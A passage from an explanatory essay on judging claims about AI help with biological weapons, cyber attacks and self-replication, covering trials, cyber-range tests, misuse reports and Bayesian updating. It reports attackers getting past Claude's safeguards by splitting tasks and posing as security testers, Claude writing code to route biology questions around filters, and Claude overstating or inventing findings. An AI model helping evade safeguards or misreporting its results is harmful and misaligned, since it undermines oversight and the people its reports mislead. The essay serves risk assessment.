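| Growing cells (core) | 53 | 42 | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 12 | 14 | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 14 | 9 | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
| Measuring RNA | 8 | 5 | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 |
| All three core tasks | 4 | 5 | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but every interval includes 1, which would mean no difference. The clearest sign of a benefit came from growing cells, where AI users also succeeded about six days sooner. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, 80% of the AI group and 63% of the internet group succeeded at this task, a statistically significant difference. But Hong and colleagues tested several outcomes without correcting for the number of tests, so one significant result is only modest evidence.

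They also recorded how far people got before failing. The AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 steps. Anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, so this is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be. It still suggests that AI helped people to start and to keep going, even when they didn't finish.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI would multiply the success rate at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. (The interval for the three core tasks has the same upper end but was calculated from the raw counts by a different method.) They put the probability that AI helps at all at 85.5%, which leaves about a one-in-seven chance that it makes no difference or hinders people.

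The same model's estimate of uplift for completing the three core tasks is only 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. Applying the 1.42 to each task and multiplying would give 1.42³, or about 2.9, which is above that entire interval. A person who gets help with growing cells but can't assemble the DNA still can't complete the core tasks.

### Why nine completions settle so little

Only nine people in the trial completed the core tasks. If two more AI users had completed them, the AI group's completion rate would have been higher than the other group's, at 7.8% against 6.6%. The comparison is therefore poor evidence that AI doesn't help.

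The interval for the core tasks is wide, with ratios from 0.24 to 2.62. If the internet group's rate of 6.6% is the baseline, that range corresponds to between about one and about 13 finishers among the 77 AI users. With so few finishers, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and it would have missed a tripling about one time in four.

The researchers hadn't planned for such a weak test, because they expected success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, or about 45 finishers in all. For a companion survey, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts to predict the results. Hong and colleagues cite forecasts of 12% and 27%, which would have produced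 about 30 finishers. The forecasters overestimated how well novices in both groups would do and how much difference AI would make.

The trial doesn't establish danger either. The 1.42 estimate was made after the fact, and its interval includes the possibility of no effect. The participants also had an easier job than a real attacker. They worked in a fully equipped laboratory, didn't have to acquire materials from outside, and never had to join the tasks into one project, so the results are an upper bound in these respects.

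In other ways, they may be too low. An attacker could take longer than eight weeks, ask other people for help and become better at using AI. In the trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to look at, but it isn't clear that this held them back, since neither uploading more images nor using the models more predicted success at growing cells. The models are also now more than a year old.

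The strong claim that mid-2025 models turned most novices into competent virologists over a summer looks wrong. Even at the top of the 95% interval for the AI group's own success rate, only about 13% of novices would complete the core tasks.

### Lack of skill or bad advice?

There are two main explanations for why models did so well on question sets but helped so little in the laboratory. Novices may have lacked tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and find hard to put into words. If so, better advice would help only a little. Or the models may have given bad advice, in which case better models could help a great deal.

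Michael Imperiale, a virologist at the University of Michigan, told Hindustan Times that making a virus isn't as simple as putting genetic material into cells and hoping. Part of the difficulty is knowing why a delicate experiment failed and how to fix it, which a textbook alone can't teach. According to a 2025 report from the research organisation RAND, cited by The Straits Times, turning a model's output into a weapon still requires specialised expertise and the ability to translate instructions into laboratory work.

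RAND has also published the opposing case. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that safety assessments create a false sense of security by treating the need for tacit knowledge as a barrier. It cites a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical work and built a bomb. His case shows that at least one determined attacker could do such work, but not how often such attackers succeed, because those who fail are much less likely to become known. Building a bomb also poses different problems from working with a living organism.

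Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience at SecureBio to argue, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, that the simplest path to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. If they are right, an attacker's inexperience is a weak defence even without AI.

The trial contains evidence for both sides. In the internet group, 55% managed to grow cells without a teacher, although the task was supposed to depend heavily on tacit knowledge. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, so some know-how seems to be easier to show than to describe. But assembling DNA depends more on getting the details right, and the models often recommended the wrong sequences and supplies. It was the only task on which the AI group did worse than the internet group. Joe Torres, a co-author, told Hindustan Times that models would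 often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a new analysis of the participants' conversations with the models. They found that the models often gave bad advice, so tacit knowledge wasn't the only barrier, and that 2026 models give more accurate advice. That improvement is a good reason to stop treating the trial as a measure of current models.

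More accurate advice on a screen can't replace a second trial, though, because the same kind of evidence led people to expect far more from the first trial than it delivered. Nobody seems to have published a randomized laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models, so the effect of the improvement is unknown. A new trial could separate the two explanations by adding a third group with correct written instructions and no AI. If most of that group also failed, skill would be the main obstacle, and better models would help less.

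### What it means to reach a threshold

Developers have had to choose their safeguards before anyone settled these questions. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stronger protections against the model helping with weapons. Anthropic says it made this "precautionary decision" because the model's test results had improved. In July 2025 OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as "High" capability in biology and chemistry, also as a precaution. Hindustan Times reports that the companies could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons.

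"We can't rule it out" is a much weaker claim than "we have shown it". A company that adds safeguards when it can't rule out a danger accepts that some of them may prove unnecessary, which is reasonable when leaving out a needed safeguard could be catastrophic. A headline that a model has "reached" a danger level usually omits which of the two claims the company made.

Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons: CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. According to the summary in *CB Threat Models*, a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain a known weapon and use it, with the potential for catastrophic damage. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1, and applies safeguards accordingly. In its June 2026 *System Card: Claude Fable 5 &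 Claude Mythos 5*, it judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, though without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

The evidence for crossing CB-1 is narrower than the definition, which covers every stage from making or obtaining a weapon to using it. *CB Threat Models* lists the model's ability to give specific, actionable information, combine knowledge from different fields and save even experts a lot of time. These reasons all concern knowledge. They justify safeguards, but they don't demonstrate that a science graduate with the model could produce a weapon.

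Anthropic also considers the catastrophic risk in this category "very low but not negligible". A model can cross a capability threshold and still pose a low risk, because the risk also depends on how many people try, whether the safeguards stop them and what happens at the other stages.

### What Anthropic found on its own platform

Tests can't show whether anyone is using AI to make biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could also support biological weapons. Anthropic says that, to its knowledge, no private company had published such evidence before.

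The first case began in May 2026, when a safety filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. A military institute was to carry out the proposed research, which would have made a virus more harmful. The request came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists in regions where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days. The platform also began sending biology questions to other companies' models with looser safeguards. Claude had written much of the code for this, treating the task as a fix for excessive refusals.

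In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on a dangerous virus. Filters on Anthropic's stronger models limited this work to its weakest ones, which Anthropic estimates gave mainly clerical help. In the third case, a customer of another reseller had Claude Opus 5, a much stronger model, draft a complete grant application in about an hour, including the hypothesis and the experimental design. The filters allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken a virus.

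The last two cases involved computational work on toxins, largely with medical aims. The filters mostly didn't interfere, because Anthropic had designed them to keep novices from obtaining known catastrophic weapons. In one of these cases, the researcher told Claude to keep the descriptions in progress reports vague.

Anthropic considers these cases evidence that researchers linked to certain states routinely get around its controls, "not of the imminence of biological threats", and it doesn't assert that any of these scientists intended harm. The press was less careful. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* stated that researchers had used the models "to develop biological weapons". Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* has a similar headline, but quotes Jacob Klein, Anthropic's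 head of threat intelligence, calling it "an incredibly nuanced situation".

Answering the same request can help someone make a vaccine or a weapon. Anthropic notes that skilled actors exploit this by disguising dangerous work as ordinary research, and it cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programs. So the lack of any stated intent to harm isn't strong evidence of innocence, though it isn't evidence of guilt either, and most scientists who study dangerous viruses have good reasons to do so.

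Unlike the people in the trial, the users in these cases were working scientists, and some apparently had access to laboratories and samples. Claude contributed planning, analysis and writing. An expert can recognize a wrong answer that would set a novice back by weeks, so the small effect in the trial is weak evidence of how much AI helps experts. No one has measured the uplift in these cases, and "mainly clerical" is Anthropic's own judgement.

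Outsiders can't check that judgement, because Anthropic withheld the names of the scientists and institutions to protect them. Anthropic also chose the most notable cases it had, so its search of 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states is a better guide to proportions. That search found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

### What agents have done in laboratories

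The most relevant results for judging the claim that an agent could make a weapon itself come from automated laboratories, where software instructs robots to mix, heat and measure samples. Semafor's *AI bioterrorism risk on the rise, warns leading scientist* reports that GPT-5 "autonomously operated 36,000 experiments" in a robotic laboratory and cut the cost of producing a protein by 40%.

This achievement shows that a model can learn from physical results as well as from text. But "autonomously" describes only part of the work. People gave the model a harmless goal with a cost that was easy to measure, and they built and stocked the laboratory it used. The number of experiments is also a poor measure of independence. Robotic laboratories run many small experiments in each batch, so the model made far fewer than 36,000 separate decisions.

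GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes a similar division of labour. Agents can increasingly do some biological design work on a computer by themselves, and in early examples AI drives the choice of experiments while people do the physical work. Further laboratory automation, which GovAI treats as a future possibility, would be important because it would remove some of the people who now see what an experiment involves and can refuse to run it.

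Agents are also unreliable at planning research. *TwinLab-Bench* (2026) tested whether they could design their own experiments in simulated copies of real laboratories, with most results drawn from real data. The best model averaged less than 50 points out of 100. Claude Opus 5.5's most common experimental error was accepting an explanation without running a test that could distinguish it from the alternatives. An agent that does this may spend weeks building on a mistake. But the benchmark measures scientific reasoning, and following a known method might require less of it than making a new discovery.

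AI-designed viruses have attracted even more attention. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI to write complete genomes. Sixteen of the designs became working bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), which infected and killed the bacteria they were tested on. This was the first demonstration that a model can design a whole working genome. It is relevant to the concern behind CB-2, that AI might contribute to something new.

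The models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, are specialized systems that produce genetic sequences much as a language model produces text. The researchers chose the project, ordered the materials and ran the laboratory, so the result isn't evidence about agents. They also chose a target that is harmless to humans, so the result doesn't show that AI can design a virus that infects people.

An agent working alone would have to get materials and laboratory time. RAND recommends several layers of safeguards, including access restrictions and screening of orders for materials, which would also hinder an agent. An agent might get past them by deceiving a supplier or hiring someone who didn't know what the work was for. No agent is publicly known to have done either to make a weapon. In July's incidents, Mythos 5 couldn't even get the money for a phone number.

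## Judging claims about cyber weapons

Researchers have demonstrated more dangerous capability with cyber weapons than with any other kind. Malicious software is text, so an agent can make it without a laboratory. Researchers can also test a complete attack, because a test network can run the same software as a real company and nobody gets hurt if an agent takes it over. The laboratory trial with novices, by contrast, had to keep its tasks separate for safety.

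A headline about an AI cyber weapon may refer to an agent that found a flaw in a program, wrote code to exploit one, or got through a whole network. Getting through a network takes many steps in a row, so end-to-end tests are the most informative.

### A simulated attack in 32 steps

AISI tests agents on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company network. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to complete control of the network, and AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to finish them.

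In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10.

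The rise from 3 to 6 is weak evidence by itself. If the two versions were equally able and 9 of the 20 attempts succeeded, the newer version would have at least 6 of those successes about 18% of the time. But the newer version also completed 3 of 10 attempts on Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system that the earlier version had never completed, so the improvement is probably real.

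As in the replication tests, small gains at each step would be enough to greatly increase the share of attempts that finish. If all 32 steps were equally hard, raising the chance of success at each from 96.3% to 98.4% would double that share from 30% to 60%.

The results also depend on how much computing the model can use. AISI's paper *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models from an eighteen-month period. Multiplying the amount of computing by a given factor raised performance by about the same amount each time, with no sign of levelling off. A model that fails with a small amount of computing may therefore succeed with more.

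The Last Ones was much easier to attack than a defended network. The agents already had access to it, it had no defensive software, and nobody was trying to stop them. There was also no penalty for setting off an alarm. If each step had, for illustration, a 5% chance of alerting someone who would end the attack, only 19% of attacks would get through all 32 steps unnoticed, and a 60% success rate would fall to about 12%. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks, but couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

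### How fast the ability is growing

AISI measures the trend with a separate set of smaller tasks. It estimates how long each task would take an expert, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the figure for the best models was doubling every 8 months, which means it grows 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026 AISI had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, which means 5.9-fold a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted.

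AISI doesn't know whether the two models began a faster trend or were an isolated jump. It timed human experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and estimated the rest. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the test can no longer measure the limit of such a model's ability. The earlier trend, however, doesn't depend on any one model, since leaving out any of them still gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

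The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a similar result from another group. Lyptus Research, an AI safety company, worked with ten security professionals and found that these capabilities have doubled every 5.7 months since 2024.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says the latest models continue long-term trends and are not a sudden jump. As an example, it cites an early 2025 forecast of scores on a software-engineering test, which proved largely correct a year later. This supports the claim for software engineering, but the forecast ended in early 2026, so it can't show whether progress in cyber ability has sped up since. Even steady growth wouldn't be very reassuring if it meant doubling every five or six months.

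### What OpenAI means by "Critical"

OpenAI's safety framework has a "High" and a "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, important real systems and write working attacks on them, without human help.
- Given only a general goal, it can devise a new way of attacking well-protected targets and carry out the whole attack.

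On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) stated that the company "cannot rule out" this level for its upcoming model Astra. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. On 1 September, its *Path to Astra* (2026) named GPT-6 Astra the first model to reach the level. That is a positive finding, unlike the precautionary decisions developers made about biological weapons in 2025.

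OpenAI's evidence is mostly about finding and exploiting flaws. Astra got a perfect score on a benchmark of known flaws, but it might have seen the answers in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did far better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then had it work on a well-protected browser and operating system. It found unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks.

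These results are impressive and go well beyond exploiting weaknesses that researchers planted. But OpenAI was judging its own model, and a browser and an operating system are not obviously "many" critical systems. The published tests are better evidence of Astra's skill than of the breadth that OpenAI's definition requires.

The Critical label also does not mean that any customer can use the model this way. OpenAI restricted the advanced cyber features to a small group of testers at first. In OpenAI's tests of prompts designed to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each request had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, someone who made ten would have a 59% chance of getting at least one answer. Refusals alone would not stop a persistent attacker, but OpenAI also monitors accounts, so the attacker would risk discovery.

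### A network with no planted way in

Independent evidence on the second condition came three months later, on 1 December, when AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a harder range in which the researchers had not planted any route for an attacker. The agents' only guidance was their goal, which was to gain administrative control of the systems in the research part of a fictional company's network.

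Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's results imply a true success rate of at least 74% under these conditions (95% interval).

| | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Planted route for the attacker | Yes | No |
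| Automatic security software | No | Yes |
| People or AI responding to alerts | No | No |
| Agent's starting point | Inside the network | Further inside than AISI intended, without login details |
| Best result | 6 of 10 attempts | 12 of 12 attempts |

According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), a network configuration error let the agents reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. AISI had also switched off one of Windows' protections because it didn't work well in the simulation, and had disabled the models' own safeguards. The network was small and had no cloud services, which is unusual for a company today.

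AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The result is a floor for the models' ability, because a better harness, a larger budget or a human helper might have improved it. But it is also an upper bound on how often the same agents would succeed against a comparable network that someone was monitoring.

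Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which had reviewed the range's security design, takes a similar view. Its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warns that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh, NCSC's deputy technology chief, as saying that the results are not proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organization, or that it could evade a capable security team. Haigh also thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. The lack of defenders is therefore a good reason to doubt that the results apply to a bank, but a poor reason to doubt that they apply to a small firm with no security staff.

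Companies can restrict their own models, but not open-weight ones. For models from 2025, AISI found that the best open-weight models trailed the leaders on its cyber tests by 6 to 10 months. In July 2026 it found that the gap had narrowed. Even with the older gap, an open-weight model would reach Astra's September 2026 level on such tests between March and July 2027.

### People's part in a real espionage campaign

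Tests on cyber ranges are evidence about capability. The most detailed public case of actual use is in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group, which it believes was sponsored by the Chinese state, using Claude to attack about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. A few of the attacks succeeded.

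Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. The attackers split the operation into small tasks that each looked harmless on its own, and told Claude they worked for security companies testing their clients' defences. Claude then examined networks, found weaknesses, tried stolen login details and sorted the data it found.

People chose the targets and built the harness. They also approved each important escalation, including the move from examining a network to attacking it and the final choice of data to steal. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours finding and testing a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

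The 80% to 90% figure is a share of the activity, much as Anthropic's figure for code is a share of the lines. Five minutes of approval is a tiny share of the work, but the attack could not go ahead without it. The campaign is good evidence that an agent can do most of the work of a real attack, but it is not evidence that an agent would start one.

People had to check Claude's results too. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by claiming to have login details that didn't work. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Newer models may make fewer such errors, but the ranges don't test this well, because an agent gains nothing by falsely claiming success when the researchers can check the outcome.

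A year later, more attackers were working this way. In its September 2026 misuse report, Anthropic described state groups and lone criminals who let agents carry out most of an attack. A Russian espionage group used agents to rebuild its malware whenever security products detected it. Criminals linked to a group called ShinyHunters stole data belonging to roughly 200 customers of one software company, and agents did nearly all of the work. Across the cases, people still chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. None of the cyber cases involved Anthropic's Mythos models.

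Anthropic's cases don't support its general conclusion that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers", which CyberScoop restated as a claim that AI has removed state hackers' skill advantage. Like the biology cases in the same report, these were the most notable ones Anthropic had, so they would not include unskilled people who tried the same thing and failed.

### The 832 banned accounts

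*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) gives a better idea of ordinary misuse because it covers a larger sample of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026.

Most of these people used Claude to prepare. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that 560 of the accounts (67.3%) used it for tasks such as writing malware. Only 54 (6.5%) used it to move through a network they had already entered, as agents did in the espionage campaign and on AISI's ranges. In early 2026, then, typical misuse was well behind what the best agents could do in a test.

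In the study, the share of accounts that Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. If the two halves were about equal in size, chance would rarely shift the share by more than 7 percentage points, so something other than chance caused the rise, though it may not have been a change in the attackers. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed, and they included only accounts with enough detail to classify. If Anthropic got better at noticing its most dangerous users, the share would rise even if those users were no more common than before.

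The risk score also depends partly on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Claude graded each person's skill from their prompts, and automatic classifiers helped to rate the harm. Because the harm could be potential as well as actual, a high score doesn't mean that an attack succeeded. Some findings are also partly circular. For example, people who used Claude to move through networks had unusually high scores, but the scoring gives extra weight to that activity.

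The comparison of skill levels is more useful. The least skilled people used about 16 different techniques on average, and the most skilled used about 20. If the skill grades are roughly right, this suggests that Claude let beginners attempt almost as wide a range of techniques as experts, though not necessarily with as much success.

### Is it only the cost that has changed?

Sceptics argue that AI makes familiar attacks easier to carry out but doesn't create new kinds of attack. Much of the evidence supports them. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* covers the NCSC's annual report, which found that AI makes attacks "easier, faster, and cheaper to execute". 88% of incidents in large organizations began in one of four familiar ways, such as phishing or the misuse of a valid account. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, blames years of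 neglected basic protections. The 2025 espionage campaign fits this account, because the attackers relied overwhelmingly on tools that anyone could already download.

The 88% figure describes only how incidents began, though, and AI may have changed what happened afterwards. The report also covers a year that ended in August 2026, just before OpenAI released Astra.

A fall in cost can have large effects too. An attack is worth making, in money terms, if

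*p* × *B* > *c*,

where *p* is its chance of success, *B* is what the attacker would gain and *c* is what the attempt costs. Suppose that *p* is 10% and that hiring a skilled person for the job costs $10,000. Only victims worth more than $100,000 are then worth attacking. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168, according to Help Net Security. At that price, any victim worth more than $1,680 would do. The real cost would be higher, since an attacker also has to get past the model's safeguards and find a way in, but many organizations that were once too small to bother with could become targets.

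Some results suggest that AI models can offer attackers more than cheaper labour. On Zero Energy, the Astra models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools, and AISI had seen nothing like it on its earlier ranges. Skilled people do the same things, but very few can find unknown flaws in a well-protected browser, and an attacker may be unable to hire one. With enough computing power, one model could do such work in many places at once.

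The sceptics are mostly right so far about attacks that have happened. The public cases largely involve known methods, used faster and at larger scale under human direction. The Russian group's self-repairing software comes closest to an exception, because it could weaken a defence that depends on recognizing known programs.

NCSC's *Cyber chief* (November 2026) warns that AI-powered attacks will hit Britain's critical infrastructure within two years. The forecast has a date, but "AI-powered" could describe an attack by a person who used a chatbot to write phishing emails. The Jakarta Post already applies the similar term "AI-assisted" to recent attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. A stricter forecast would count only attacks where investigators had logs showing that an agent, not a person, carried out most of the steps.

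## Setting a level of concern and revising it

It is hard to put a probability on a forecast as loose as "AI-powered attacks within two years". It is easier with a precise claim, such as that during 2027 a population of AI copies will keep itself going for at least 30 days, on machines that nobody gave it, while people who know about it try to remove it. The claim would still hold if a criminal launched the first copies, as long as no person launched more during those 30 days.

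### Turning evidence into a probability

Suppose a reader starts by giving this claim a 5% chance. (The figure is only an illustration.) That means odds of 1 to 19, because the claim is 19 times as likely to be false as true. Each new piece of evidence then changes the odds:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence, if the claim is true) ÷ P(evidence, if the claim is false)

This is Bayes' rule for odds. The probability is the odds divided by one plus the odds. For example, a factor of 1.5 raises the odds from 0.0526 to 0.0789, and 0.0789 ÷ 1.0789 is 7.3%. The chances in this table are invented too.

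| Evidence | Chance of seeing it if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Factor | 5% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A viral screenshot of agents plotting | 99% | 97% | 1.02 | 5.1% |
| A successful laboratory test under easy conditions | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 7.3% |
| A confirmed copy that outlasts efforts to remove it | 40% | 2% | 20 | 51% |

The screenshot barely matters, even though it fits the claim perfectly, because people would post such screenshots even if no agent could copy itself. The laboratory test deserves more weight, but agents could break into weak servers in a laboratory even if real networks stopped every copy. The confirmed copy would be very surprising if the claim were false, but it still leaves the claim about as likely to be false as true, because one persistent copy may never start a population.

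Two people can agree on every factor and still reach different conclusions if they start from different estimates. The confirmed copy would raise an estimate of 1% to 17%, and one of 20% to 83%. Stating the starting estimate and the factors separately lets others see which of them they dispute.

Finding no evidence also lowers the estimate, if someone was looking. Suppose investigators would have a 50% chance of noticing signs of a coming replicator by the end of June 2027. If they report nothing by then, the odds are multiplied by 0.5 and the estimate falls from 5% to 2.6%. If their chance of noticing was only 10%, the odds are multiplied by 0.9 and the estimate falls only to 4.5%.

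### Why ten articles on one study count once

The factor of 1.5 applies only once to a laboratory test, even if ten newspapers report it. Once the test is public, newspapers will write about it whether or not a replicator is coming, so each further article has a factor close to 1 unless it adds something new, such as the opinion of an expert who has examined the data. Applying 1.5 for all ten articles would wrongly multiply the odds by 58 and take the estimate from 5% to 75%.

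Several reports of a claim can all come from one source, as happened with an interview that Dario Amodei gave to Ezra Klein of the New York Times in April 2024. Futurism wrote an article about the interview, and This Week Health's *Anthropic CEO Says That by Next Year, AI Models Could Be Able* passed on Futurism's story. The Lifeboat Foundation posted a one-line version of the claim. Dylan Curious, in *CEO of Major AI Company Makes WILD Prediction*, told newsletter readers that what Amodei described could happen "as soon as next year".

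Evidence from separate experiments can overlap too. Palisade's study and the AI worm study came from different teams, but both used planted weaknesses and undefended machines, so neither is strong evidence on whether copies could survive on a defended network. If the first study has a factor of 1.5 and the second adds a factor of only 1.1, the estimate rises to 8.0%. Giving the second study the full 1.5 as well would raise it to 10.6%.

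### What sources stand to gain

AI companies can profit from alarm, because a dangerous model also sounds impressive. Fortune reported in June 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing to go public, which gives both a reason to impress investors. A warning from a company with this motive may still be true, but it is weaker evidence. If a company would issue a certain warning 90% of the time when the danger is real and 80% of the time when it isn't, the warning multiplies the odds of danger by only 1.125, which raises a 5% probability to 5.6%. Motives matter less when a company publishes a test that others can rerun.

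The same companies can also profit from playing a danger down, since a serious finding may delay a product or bring regulation. A company's sacrifices are therefore more informative than its statements. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a two-week pause in part of its training and new monitoring that would use roughly 20% as much computing as the work being monitored. OpenAI evidently took the risk seriously, but it was responding to a break-in and to a model's hacking ability, so these measures are weak evidence about replicators.

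Writers who aren't selling anything can still leave out the conditions of a result. The Otago Daily Times headline *Anthropic warns AI models may soon self-replicate* is too short to mention that the devices in Anthropic's test were unlocked. Live in the Future's *AI Self-Replication Jumped from 6% to 81% in One Year* has less excuse because it is a longer article. It explains that Claude installed copies of Qwen, a different model, but then writes that Palisade proved "Anthropic's own model could do it four out of five times".

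The article also predicts a 95% success rate by early 2027 from a curve through three points. One point, about 40% in late 2025, is the article's own estimate, but Palisade measured 16% for Claude Opus 4.5, the Claude model from that time. Even the predicted 95% would be a success rate against weak targets.

### Amodei's forecasts of 2024 and 2026

In the 2024 interview, Amodei explained Anthropic's AI safety levels, which tie stricter safeguards to more dangerous abilities. According to *KleinAmpdei Transcript Truncated*, a copy of the transcript on a blog, Klein asked what would trigger level 4. Amodei named two triggers, a model that greatly increased the military abilities of states and various measures showing that models "are pretty close to being able to replicate and survive in the wild".

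Without the question, that phrase sounds like a description of 2024 models, which he placed at level 2. He guessed that level 4 "could happen anywhere from 2025 to 2028" and added, "I could be wrong." The headline "by next year" kept only the earliest year of his range and omitted that a model could reach level 4 through military uses alone, or by coming close to replicating itself without succeeding.

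His forecast for level 4 remains open until the end of 2028. In laboratory tests, agents have come much closer to the "replicate" part, but nobody has shown that they can "survive in the wild".

Two of his other guesses in the interview can now be checked. He thought level 3 could easily arrive in 2024 or 2025, and Anthropic activated its level 3 safeguards in May 2025, though only as a precaution. He also guessed that agents would need 3 to 24 months before they worked really well on tasks with 20 or 30 steps in a row. In April 2026, at the end of that period, Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which is roughly what he expected, if a little late. These two decent guesses are a reason not to dismiss the third, though they are a short record.

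The misreported version also became a play-money forecasting question, *By the end of 2025, will AI models, as Dario Amodei speculates*. The answer would be yes if Amodei, OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta publicly claimed that models had met the condition. One participant commented that the rule about Amodei was "the only reason I'm not betting it down to zero". Such a rule makes the question partly a bet on what executives will say. Independent records of running copies would settle it much better.

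In September 2026, Amodei warned that within a year AI might hijack "the entire internet" with "a persistent botnet". Unlike forecasts of what AI will be able to do, this one concerns an event. But because he said "might", he can't be proved wrong, whether or not it happens by September 2027.

Suppose he meant a 10% chance and a sceptic says 1%. The chance of nothing happening is then 90% by his estimate and 99% by the sceptic's, so if nothing happens, the odds that he was the better judge fall by only about 9%. If an AI-run botnet did appear, those odds would rise tenfold. Deciding beforehand what counts as his prediction coming true would be fairest, because a botnet of two million devices, the size of Kimwolf, would support his general concern but fall far short of "the entire internet".

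### How "not yet" goes out of date

Reassuring assessments need dates as much as alarming forecasts do. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy that defines its High and Critical levels, stated that its models "aren't yet capable enough to pose severe risks" in areas like biology and cybersecurity, even without safeguards. It also warned that models with that capability were close. Three months later, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology as a precaution. Less than 17 months after the framework's statement, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity.

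RepliBench found no credible threat of self-replication. Thirteen months later, in May 2026, Palisade reported its chain of copies. The earlier finding may have been right, since Palisade's chain ran on weak, rented machines. But a reader who cited RepliBench's finding in mid-2026 would have had a badly outdated picture of what agents could do.

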